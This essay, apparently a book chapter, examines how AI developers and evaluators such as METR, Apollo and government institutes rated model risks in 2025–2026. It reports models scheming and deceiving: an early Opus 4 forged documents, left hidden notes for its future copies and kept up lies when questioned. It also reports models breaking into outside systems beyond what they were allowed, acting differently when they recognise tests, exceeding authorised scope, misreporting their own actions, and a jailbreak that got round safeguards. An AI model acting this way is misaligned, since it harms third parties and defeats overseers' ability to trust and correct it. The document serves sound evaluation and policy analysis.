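In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the rating. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Anthropic expected a deceptive model to reveal its deception there. METR thought a model could learn in training to pursue a bad goal without writing about it, but considered this unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4.

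Anthropic removed details of its training methods from the public version of its risk report, and METR, which had read the full text, thought this reasonable. But METR could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation it had used for Opus 4 than for earlier models. METR also managed to interview only one employee to check the company's answers to a list of assumptions.

Anthropic changed one of those answers after a follow-up question. It had first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalized for writing down a bad thought may still act on it without writing it down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reviewer who had only read the draft would have relayed the first answer.

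### A survey of sixteen people

In February 2026 Anthropic published a sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, and rated the risk "very low but not negligible". METR again agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Its main objections were that Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in Anthropic's tests because it could tell they were tests, and that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

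Anthropic redacted five passages, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought publishing them would not have helped the public much. It reached the same conclusion in its second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered a revised version from March.

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was broader and began a regular series. One part covered automated R&D, the danger that a model could take over research in AI or another field and speed it up enough to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low because Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

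METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) analyses the survey. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who thought the chance was 1 in 1,000 had to choose the same answer as one who thought it was 45 per cent. Even if everyone chose "unlikely", the survey could not show that the probability was very low.

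Five of the 16 had at first given a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR summarised the results more accurately, writing that after the follow-up 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent and one had not given a direct answer.

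METR also doubted that staff could judge this well, because of a trial it had run in 2025. The 16 experienced programmers in the trial believed that AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but the tools had made them 19 per cent slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but the trial shows how badly people can misjudge AI's effect on their own work.

METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not establish the "very low" rating, and that it would probably have disagreed with the rating on that evidence alone. It accepted the rating because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible report of Opus 4.6 automating an important field of research. The lack of such reports is fairly good evidence, since people would probably have noticed a model that could replace researchers. METR sent its review to Anthropic on 27 April, after the model's release,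 so this evidence, the best argument for the rating, came too late for the release decision.

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of its risk report but redacted nothing. METR (2026) published one review of the report as written and another that took into account the corrections Anthropic planned, so readers could see which mistakes METR had caught.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic rated the overall risk of its Mythos Preview model "very low, but higher than for previous models" in its April 2026 assessment. It also admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant safety risks at this level of capability, but said the same standard of rigour would not be good enough for more capable models.

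Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026) for August covered misalignment, automated R&D, and chemical and biological weapons. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had raised its misalignment risk rating to "low". Anthropic explained in the system card released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that it had become less certain after Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during its cybersecurity tests.

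The rating for chemical and biological weapons also got worse, this time retrospectively. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the bioweapon filters had been off for exchanges with contractors for eleven months. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. The February rating had therefore assumed a safeguard that was partly missing.

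METR reviewed two parts of the August report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review but redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments.

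For automated R&D, METR had much more access. It agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold. In its accompanying assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR could say whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to withhold information that could help competitors. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

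METR therefore knew the most about Anthropic in the assessment that readers were least able to check. Readers have to trust METR's judgement there, but METR at least told them how much they were taking on trust.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls the risk reports valuable for transparency but says they still rely largely on self-reporting. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought "low" was the right rating for misalignment, but he rejected Anthropic's claim that its threat modelling was sufficient, because addressing eight listed routes to disaster leaves out the unlisted ones. He also noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

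### What "very low" tells a decision-maker

Readers cannot tell from the words alone how far apart "low" and "very low" are. In its review of the pilot report, METR agreed in the summary that the risk was "low" and later in the text that it was "very low", apparently meaning the same thing. Ten months later, news outlets reported a change from one of these terms to the other.

The cost-loss rule shows why the difference matters. Suppose that delaying a model for three months would cost its developer $2 billion and prevent a possible disaster that would cost $1 trillion. The developer should delay if the probability of the disaster is above 1 in 500. If "very low" means 1 in 100, releasing the model has an expected loss of $10 billion, and the developer should delay. If it means 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $10 million, and the developer should not delay. An executive who hears only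 "very low" can't tell whether to delay.

Anthropic's August argument on misalignment makes the problem worse because it treats the risk from each kind of misalignment as the product of three factors: the chance that it exists, the harm it would be expected to cause, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to stop. The company described several of these factors in words, calling unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

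A reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 10 per cent, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean that safeguards would fail 30 to 50 per cent of the time. Multiplying these gives 0.3 to 5 per cent, which does not account for the chance that such a model would attempt something catastrophic. Mowshowitz thought even "somewhat likely" was too optimistic, because Anthropic would probably not have mitigated a flaw it had failed to notice.

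A single word also combines the probability with the uncertainty about it. Anthropic moved to "low" because it was less sure, so its best guess may not have changed much. And "very low, but higher than for previous models" could describe a 10 per cent increase or a hundredfold one. The Whakaari bulletin's "more likely than normal" left out the size of the increase too.

### How people read risk words

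The best-known experiments on this subject used the likelihood scale of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. On that scale, "unlikely" means a chance of 0 to 33 per cent and "very unlikely" means a chance below 10 per cent.

In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked 223 people to read 13 sentences from an IPCC report and say what probability each conveyed. Some participants had no guide to the probability terms, some had the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw the numerical range inside each sentence. The answers varied widely, and on average they were closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, even among people who had the table. They also varied with people's opinions about climate change.

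Budescu and colleagues later repeated the study with samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages, and again found that people's estimates tended towards 50 per cent. People understood the terms better when numbers appeared beside them. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, stress that the number has to appear beside the term every time, since readers do less well with a separate table. They also cite research showing that people overestimate the risk of vaccine side effects that regulators call "common" or "very rare".

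These results suggest that the public may take "very low" to mean a larger risk than Anthropic intends. But the participants were only estimating a number. People who have to act may instead treat a small chance as zero, as many did in L'Aquila, and a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to make the same mistake.

People can also misread numerical probabilities. According to Schneider and colleagues, people generally find "5 per cent" less alarming than the equivalent "1 in 20". They also have trouble comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700, because the larger number belongs to the smaller risk. For probabilities below 1 per cent, frequencies can be easier to read than decimals, so an evaluator might write "2 in 10,000, compared with 10 in 10,000 for the next model" and keep the same denominator throughout.

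People also misread the time window in a forecast. For the 2014 study *Communicating likelihoods and probabilities in forecasts of volcanic eruptions*, Emma Doyle and colleagues in New Zealand gave scientists and non-scientists forecasts for windows shorter than a week and asked how likely an eruption was at different points in the window. People thought an eruption was less likely today than towards the end of the window, and the scientists did not differ significantly from the non-scientists. Earlier work had found the same tendency with ten-year forecasts, where writing "within the next ten years" instead of "in the next ten years" reduced it. That change in wording did not help with the short windows.

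The forecasts gave no reason to expect the danger to grow. Suppose the chance of an eruption over five days is 20 per cent, and the daily risk stays constant until an eruption begins. The chance that it begins on the first day is about 4.4 per cent, and the chance that it begins on the fifth is about 3.7 per cent, because it may already have begun by then. Someone who thinks most of the danger comes at the end may stay through the first day, when an eruption is most likely to begin.

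An evaluator can reduce this mistake by giving the chance for the first day or week as well as for the whole window. With AI, the risk may actually grow during the window as users find better ways to apply the model. An evaluator who expects that should say so, because readers can't infer this from a single figure for the year.

### Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a study of biological risk that surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent a year. The median rose to 1.5 per cent on the assumption that AI models could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. It fell back to 0.4 per cent if a set of safeguards, including screening of synthetic DNA orders, was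 also in place.

Most of the experts did not expect models to reach that level before 2030, but a model matched the virologists in a test a few months after the experts answered. This was the only one of their forecasts that anyone could check quickly, and most of them were wrong by years. The panel's estimates for epidemics could still be good, but they deserve less trust than if this forecast had been right.

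Other researchers break a harm into steps. In December 2025, Steve Barrett and others in a group led by the French nonprofit SaferAI published nine risk models of cyberattacks. Each risk model combined estimates of the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. Human experts and AI systems estimated how an AI model's score on hacking tests would change each quantity, and the group then ran many simulations to produce a range for the total harm.

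Splitting an estimate into steps lets a critic challenge one step without rejecting the whole estimate, but the uncertainties compound. If the experts know each of four quantities only to within a factor of three either way, and the errors are independent, the product is uncertain by about a factor of nine either way, so the top of the range is about 81 times the bottom.

Experts may also disagree about a risk even after discussing it at length. In a 2022 tournament run by the same forecasting institute, participants debated for months and had an incentive to persuade one another. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median for the best forecasters was 0.38 per cent.

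Human experts are also slow and expensive, and nobody can rerun a panel under the same conditions. In their work on safety cases, Barrett and colleagues therefore tried using AI models as the experts in a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see one another's reasons and revise. This makes the procedure easier to repeat and inspect. But models trained on much the same text probably miss the same things, so agreement among ten of them may be little better evidence than one model's opinion.

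The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no similar past events to count and no accepted theory from which to calculate a probability. Forecasters have to rely on judgement, and nobody can measure how good that judgement is for events that almost never happen. On this view, writing "0.38 per cent" implies a precision that the estimate does not have.

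That is a strong objection to giving two decimal places and to basing a law on one group's median. It is weaker against a rough range for a specific harm over a few months, particularly if the same experts have also made checkable predictions. A verbal rating such as "very low" has the same problem, because it is a guess from the same evidence and hides how rough that guess is.

Very small risk estimates deserve particular suspicion because the argument behind them may be wrong, as Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in a 2010 paper on rare disasters. Suppose an evaluator's argument gives a risk of 1 in 100,000, but there is a 1 in 50 chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 1 in 200. The overall risk is 0.98 × 0.00001 + 0.02 × 0.005, or about 1 in 9,000, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

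Barrett and colleagues suggest a related choice. A developer can make a strong claim that deserves little confidence, such as "this system poses no cyber risk", or a weaker claim that is easier to support, such as that the chance of damage above a stated amount is no more than a stated percentage. The weaker claim is much more useful to someone applying the cost-loss rule.

### Why a clean test can reassure too much

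In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and disclosed three break-ins. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company came across them in August while preparing material for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

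The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Neither Anthropic nor METR knew about it when Anthropic published its sabotage report on that model in February, or when METR was reassured by weeks of public use without a major incident. METR had correctly warned that Anthropic might not yet have found all of the model's misbehaviour. The break-in happened in testing, so it might not have changed the rating, but it was highly relevant to the question that both had tried to answer.

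A test can also miss what a model is able to do. In 2025 METR thought Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks if someone built expensive software around it, for example to run it a thousand times and take the most common answer. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, the majority answer from 101 attempts is right about 98 per cent of the time. An evaluator who ran the model once would report it as unreliable, while a user who could pay for many runs would get reliable answers. METR didn't think this made Opus 4 dangerous, partly because the method was so costly.

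Tests are also limited when a model passes everything, because full marks show only that the model is at least that good, not how much better it is. This is why Anthropic fell back on its staff survey.

Some models recognise when they are being tested, and Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that this might be more common than the company believed. Suppose that 2 in 100 models like this one are seriously misaligned, that the tests catch nine in ten misaligned models that don't recognise them, and that well-behaved models always pass. If no misaligned model recognises the tests, a clean result lowers the chance of misalignment from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. But if a misaligned model would recognise the tests and behave well 80 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers it only to about 1.6 per cent. The value of a clean result therefore depends on how often misaligned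 models recognise the tests and behave well, which the evaluator may not know.

The break-ins involved a different confusion. Anthropic's testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to real systems. A model that mistakes a real environment for a test may therefore do real damage.

Even a sound assessment can be out of date by the time it is published. Anthropic (2025) extended the pilot report to Opus 4.1 but said that the report did not cover Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which had already been released. METR's review of automated R&D at Anthropic did not apply to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced before METR finished. In November 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it thought was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. The observations dated from 23 September,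 and METR referred readers to a newer assessment that drew on much more internal information.

A risk rating can stop applying when a model's circumstances change, even if the model itself does not. For its sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed the assumptions that would have to hold for the rating to apply to later models. METR wanted to add the assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards. An evaluator who lists such assumptions helps readers notice when a finding no longer applies.

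### Rewriting a risk statement

Anthropic's February conclusion on automated research, as METR summarised it, was that neither Opus 4.6 nor any weaker Anthropic model posed more than a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating R&D in some field. This names the models and the danger, but it leaves out the size of the catastrophe, the time window, the probability and the evidence. An evaluator writing at the end of April 2026 could have put it like this, with invented figures:

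The chance that Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model automates research and thereby causes a disaster killing more than 10,000 people by 31 October 2026 is very low, between 1 and 50 in 100,000. This estimate relies on outside tests of the model and on more than two months of public use without a credible report that it had automated any field of research. The staff survey had little influence because its lowest answer covered 0 to 50 per cent. The evaluator did not examine research on chemical or biological weapons in detail. The estimate does not cover Mythos Preview, and it no longer holds if the model completes a month-long research project without help, if Anthropic gives it much better tools, or if AI progress speeds up sharply.

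The limit of 10,000 deaths is arbitrary, but any limit is better than leaving each reader to imagine a different catastrophe. The range is wide because the evidence is weak. A decision-maker whose threshold is 1 in 500 can still use it, since the whole range lies below that, while one whose threshold is 1 in 10,000 would know to ask for more evidence. A single outcome can't confirm a probability of 1 in 10,000, but the conditions at the end of the statement can be checked, since anyone can see whether a model has finished a month-long project.

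If Anthropic and METR had each published a range like this, readers could have compared the two ranges. A company that privately means 1 in 50,000 and a reviewer who means 1 in 200 can both write "very low" and report that they agree.

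## Tests by outsiders before a model's release, and who decides

METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report after the model was on sale, so its objections could not affect the release. Other evaluators have tested models before release, but their findings were not binding. A developer or a government department decided how to respond, sometimes without giving reasons.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

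Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version for sabotage and deception. Apollo found this version used strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In some tests the model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself, or tried to write self-spreading malware. When testers questioned it afterwards, it sometimes kept up the deception.

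Apollo thought that these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. But the model schemed so often when deception was useful that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it "either internally or externally".

Apollo told Anthropic what to do, which volcanologists' guidance leaves to officials. Unlike a risk rating, the advice could not be mistaken for reassurance. But Apollo's summary did not state what rate of deception it would have accepted, so readers could not tell how far the model was from passing.

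Anthropic replied in the system card, the safety report it publishes with a new model, that the findings largely matched its own. It attributed them mostly, but not entirely, to the early version being too ready to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model. Anthropic had not yet fixed this flaw when Apollo ran its tests. It also objected that most of Apollo's prompts told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and that details such as a company named "SocialMedia Co." made the scenarios artificial.

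Anthropic then released a later version without results from Apollo's tests on it. Anthropic had tried similar scenarios itself, and so believed that the final model behaved roughly like models already in use. A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* thought it strange that Anthropic hired Apollo, received that advice and did not hire it again for the final model.

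The commenter has a point. By Anthropic's account, the flaw did not explain everything Apollo saw, and a fresh test by Apollo was the most direct way to find out how much of the problem remained. A model trained to stop misbehaving in known scenarios may pass the old tests without improving elsewhere. Anthropic could give this as a reason not to rerun them, but it is also a reason to ask Apollo for new ones. Apollo had also advised against letting Anthropic's staff use the early version, and Anthropic's reply to the findings did not address that advice.

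The public knows about the advice because Anthropic published Apollo's summary. Fortune (2025) reported it within two days of the release and noted that Google and OpenAI had drawn criticism for publishing similar reports late or not at all. Anthropic's openness therefore led to alarming headlines that a less open company would have avoided. Developers may respond by hiring outside testers on stricter terms.

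### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to put it into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, *More Deceptive Than Predecessor*). One tested whether the model stayed within the scope that users had authorised, and the other tested whether it reported its own actions during a task.

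OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard for release and made the decision. It gave up a launch that was weeks away, which is good evidence that its internal tests can stop a release. This one case doesn't show how high the standard is, though, because outsiders would not normally hear about a model that fell slightly short and was released anyway.

Comparison with the previous model is also an imprecise standard. Suppose a company runs 20 tests on a new model that is neither better nor worse overall, and each score is equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others. The chance that no score falls is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. A rule against any decline would block almost every such model, so somebody at OpenAI must have judged that these two declines mattered. A comparison also cannot show that the earlier model was safe enough.

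### Thresholds that developers write for themselves

Several leading developers publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities in advance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards for models with such capabilities, such as significant help with making biological weapons, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does much the same. The company sets the thresholds and can change them, its staff decide whether a model has reached one, and its executives decide whether to release the model. In the version of the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal advisory group made recommendations to the company's leaders, and OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

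Writing down a capability threshold helps because outsiders can hold the company to it and staff can point to it when a launch date is close. But its wording matters less than who has to prove what. Suppose evaluators see a 30 per cent chance that a model could help a novice build a weapon. The company need do nothing if it must add safeguards only once tests show that the model has the capability, but it has to act if safeguards are required until tests put the chance below 5 per cent.

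Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had definitely passed the threshold, but it released the model under its third, stricter level of safeguards as "a precautionary and provisional action", a phrase quoted in the same forum discussion. Nobody outside the company could have forced it to do this, and another company might interpret a similar rule less cautiously.

Developers have a financial reason to read such rules loosely. Under the cost-loss rule, a delay that costs $2 billion is worthwhile if it prevents a $1 trillion disaster whose probability is above 1 in 500. But a company can't lose more than it owns. If the developer would go bankrupt after losing $100 billion, its own threshold is 1 in 50. At any probability between 1 in 500 and 1 in 50, a developer that counts only its own money will release a model that everyone else would want it to hold back.

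Delay also hurts customers, which raises the threshold for society as a whole, and managers may care about more than money. The calculation still shows why it matters who decides on release. With Opus 4, Anthropic commissioned Apollo, judged whether it had fixed the problems Apollo found, and earned the revenue. Factories in Gujarat similarly paid their own pollution auditors, whose readings became more accurate when the researchers changed that arrangement.

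### What the government institutes do

When the British government set up its AI institute in 2023, it said the institute was not a regulator and its evaluations would not aim to designate any system as "safe". In 2025 the US Commerce Department described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government for testing, and said it would work through voluntary agreements and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Helpers Blog's *CAISI is becoming the frontier-model checkpoint* (2026).

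Formally, both institutes test models but do not approve or certify them. Each sends its findings to the developer, which can fix the problems, and each is part of a government department, so ministers can learn of the findings too. The public sees much less. Sometimes an institute publishes its own results, as the British one did for Anthropic's Mythos, but often the developer supplies the summary.

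In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had worked with the US government, the British institute, private organisations and its own teams to attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and that the tests showed the safeguards to be substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. Readers could not tell from this summary how many hours each body had contributed or which of them shared Anthropic's conclusion.

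### The American framework

President Trump signed an order on advanced AI on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), required several agencies to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which the government helps choose.

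The arrangement is voluntary. Section 3(c) rules out reading that part of the order as authority for a mandatory licence or any other compulsory approval before release. The order also gives companies no right they could enforce in court.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one model: Fable 5 for the public, with strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, and Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners, with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

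According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the danger, and the government had offered only verbal evidence. The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompt, Fable identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. This is good evidence that the flaws in the report were not hard to find. It is weaker evidence about how risky the method is, because a method that unlocks easy tasks might also unlock harder ones. Anthropic said the method had exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. The government has not published its reasons, so outsiders can't judge whether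 officials had grounds to think otherwise.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests from programmers. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable returned worldwide the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious misuse, and computing power for government research.

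While the controls were still in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not believe this kind of process should become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In early July the administration approved a general release.

Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework was voluntary in name only, because any developer could see what had happened to Anthropic. The centre is a left-leaning think tank that firmly opposes the administration, but Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to the government using power without published rules. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, who advised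 the Biden administration on technology, called the arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

The administration completed the framework around the beginning of August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for it under the Freedom of Information Act and sued. On 30 October the White House's cyber office replied that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The records include a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the two sides had reached an agreement in September.

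The government claimed three exemptions for the seven pages, covering classified material, material that another law keeps secret, and internal advice and deliberation. American courts do not usually let an agency treat a finished policy it is applying as internal deliberation, so the third exemption looks weak here, but classification is much harder to challenge.

There are good reasons to classify the tests themselves. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to fail them, and a hostile government could learn which abilities the NSA fears most. Neither reason clearly applies to the rules on who may take part, how long a review lasts or who makes the decision. The unknowns listed in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) include which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with other governments. Britain's institute depends on such sharing,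 so the answer could determine whether it gets access to the next model like Mythos.

### Adviser or licensing authority

The June order gives nobody, including the people who test a model, the power to block its release. The NSA director decides whether a model is covered. The Commerce Department used a separate power against Anthropic, based on a rival company's report. An institute that only tests models can therefore still claim to be an adviser.

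CAISI's part in the episode makes that claim harder to assess. Anthropic says that CAISI, which belongs to the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". That wording comes from Anthropic, which needed the verdict. If CAISI's testers already held this view on 12 June, the department either overruled its own experts or had not asked them. If they reached it later, their view may have helped persuade the department to lift the controls, and so worked much like a certificate.

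When a finding works as a licence, the institute that writes it has a new reason to find problems, because officials will blame it for any disaster that follows a pass and nobody will thank it for a launch that went well. The developer has the opposite bias, since delay hurts the developer but not the institute. The company also has a reason to argue over each sentence and to hand over no more than it must. If testing really is voluntary, it can refuse to take part, but few American developers would risk that after June 2026, which is why the government gets its access.

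Advice that never changes a decision has little value. Developers gave the institutes access in the hope that a good result would count for something, and a government would be foolish to ignore its own testers. An institute is still an adviser, not a licensing authority, if someone else can depart from its finding and has to explain why. For example, an institute could report that it broke a model's safeguards in 3 of 200 attempts and that each success took an expert about 40 hours. A named official would then decide by a published threshold and sign the reasons, so everyone would know who had made the judgement if the decision went against the institute.

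The American arrangement fails this test because it has no published threshold and the official reasons are secret. Britain's comes closer to passing, mainly because the institute's findings have so far had no legal force. If Parliament makes testing compulsory, which ministers have not ruled out, it will have to specify who signs.

Anthropic and Conner disagree on most points here, but both want legislation that would let the government block or restrict a dangerous model through an open process. Anthropic would benefit from rules that bind its rivals equally, but that doesn't make its position wrong. In the meantime, it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's safeguards. It would rate each jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little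 effort it needs and how easily others could find it.

A common scale would be much better than the phrase "a security concern". By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first two counts, so a government using this scale in June would probably have taken no action against Fable. That may well have been the right result, but it is also the one the scale's author wanted, so officials would do better to help write the scale than to adopt it as it is.

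### Weaknesses in cryptography

In December 2026 the developers themselves reported a danger. On 2 December three US federal bodies, including the NSA, announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments secure. The three bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice that day the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

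Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that they had made the discoveries. Each had found weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. The weaknesses did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, and they "aren't an immediate threat to the public". The companies did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

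*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI's statements as a coordinated effort to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. The L'Aquila meeting was also meant to calm people at first, but officials there told residents they didn't need to do anything. Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, urged everyone to replace the affected cryptography faster, and moved their own deadline from several years out to the first half of 2027. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) reported both the reassurance and the call for faster replacement, but other people may remember only the reassurance.

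The word "immediate" leaves out much of the risk, because an attacker can record encrypted messages now and read them later. Cryptographers use a simple rule that the mathematician Michele Mosca proposed for quantum computers. If the years the information must stay secret plus the years needed to replace the old system exceed the years until attackers can break it, the owner is already late. Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for seven years and needs three years to change systems, and attackers will be able to break the old encryption in eight years. Seven plus three is more than eight, so attackers will be able to read records sent in the last two years of the changeover while those records still need protection.

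The two official messages of 2 December may be consistent for this reason, since governments keep secrets for decades. But the rule applies to encryption that hides information. If the weakness is in digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, the main worry is forgery rather than recorded traffic. A hospital cannot tell which problem it has because nobody has named the algorithms.

The companies' new deadline gives outsiders some evidence that the danger is real, since firms don't rebuild their security years early for a remote possibility. In 2027 people will be able to see whether the companies met it.

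Outsiders cannot check how much computing power an attack would need, or what period "immediate" covers. They cannot even check whether "promptly" is accurate, because the companies have not disclosed the dates.

The case for secrecy is strong. Security researchers normally tell the maker of a faulty program first and publish some months later, once users have had time to install a fix. Replacing cryptography across the internet takes years, so publishing now would help thieves long before it helped most of their victims. But secrecy also means that only a few officials and the two companies selling the models used to find the danger judge how urgent it is.

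Anthropic and OpenAI could have kept their reports secret and still made their account checkable later by publishing a hash of each report on the day they sent it to the government. A hash function turns any document into a short string of characters, and in practice nobody can produce a different document with the same string. Once the reports were released, anyone could check the text against the published hashes and learn what the companies knew and when. This works only if the hash function is sound, which the companies would be best placed to judge in this case. Their statement contains no hashes, but they could still publish them.

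As of early December 2026, the outcome is unknown. The companies may release their methods once most systems have changed over, and cryptographers could then judge whether "no immediate threat" was a fair description. Someone else may also find the same weaknesses first. The companies point out in their statement that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

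## The legal position of AI evaluators in 2026

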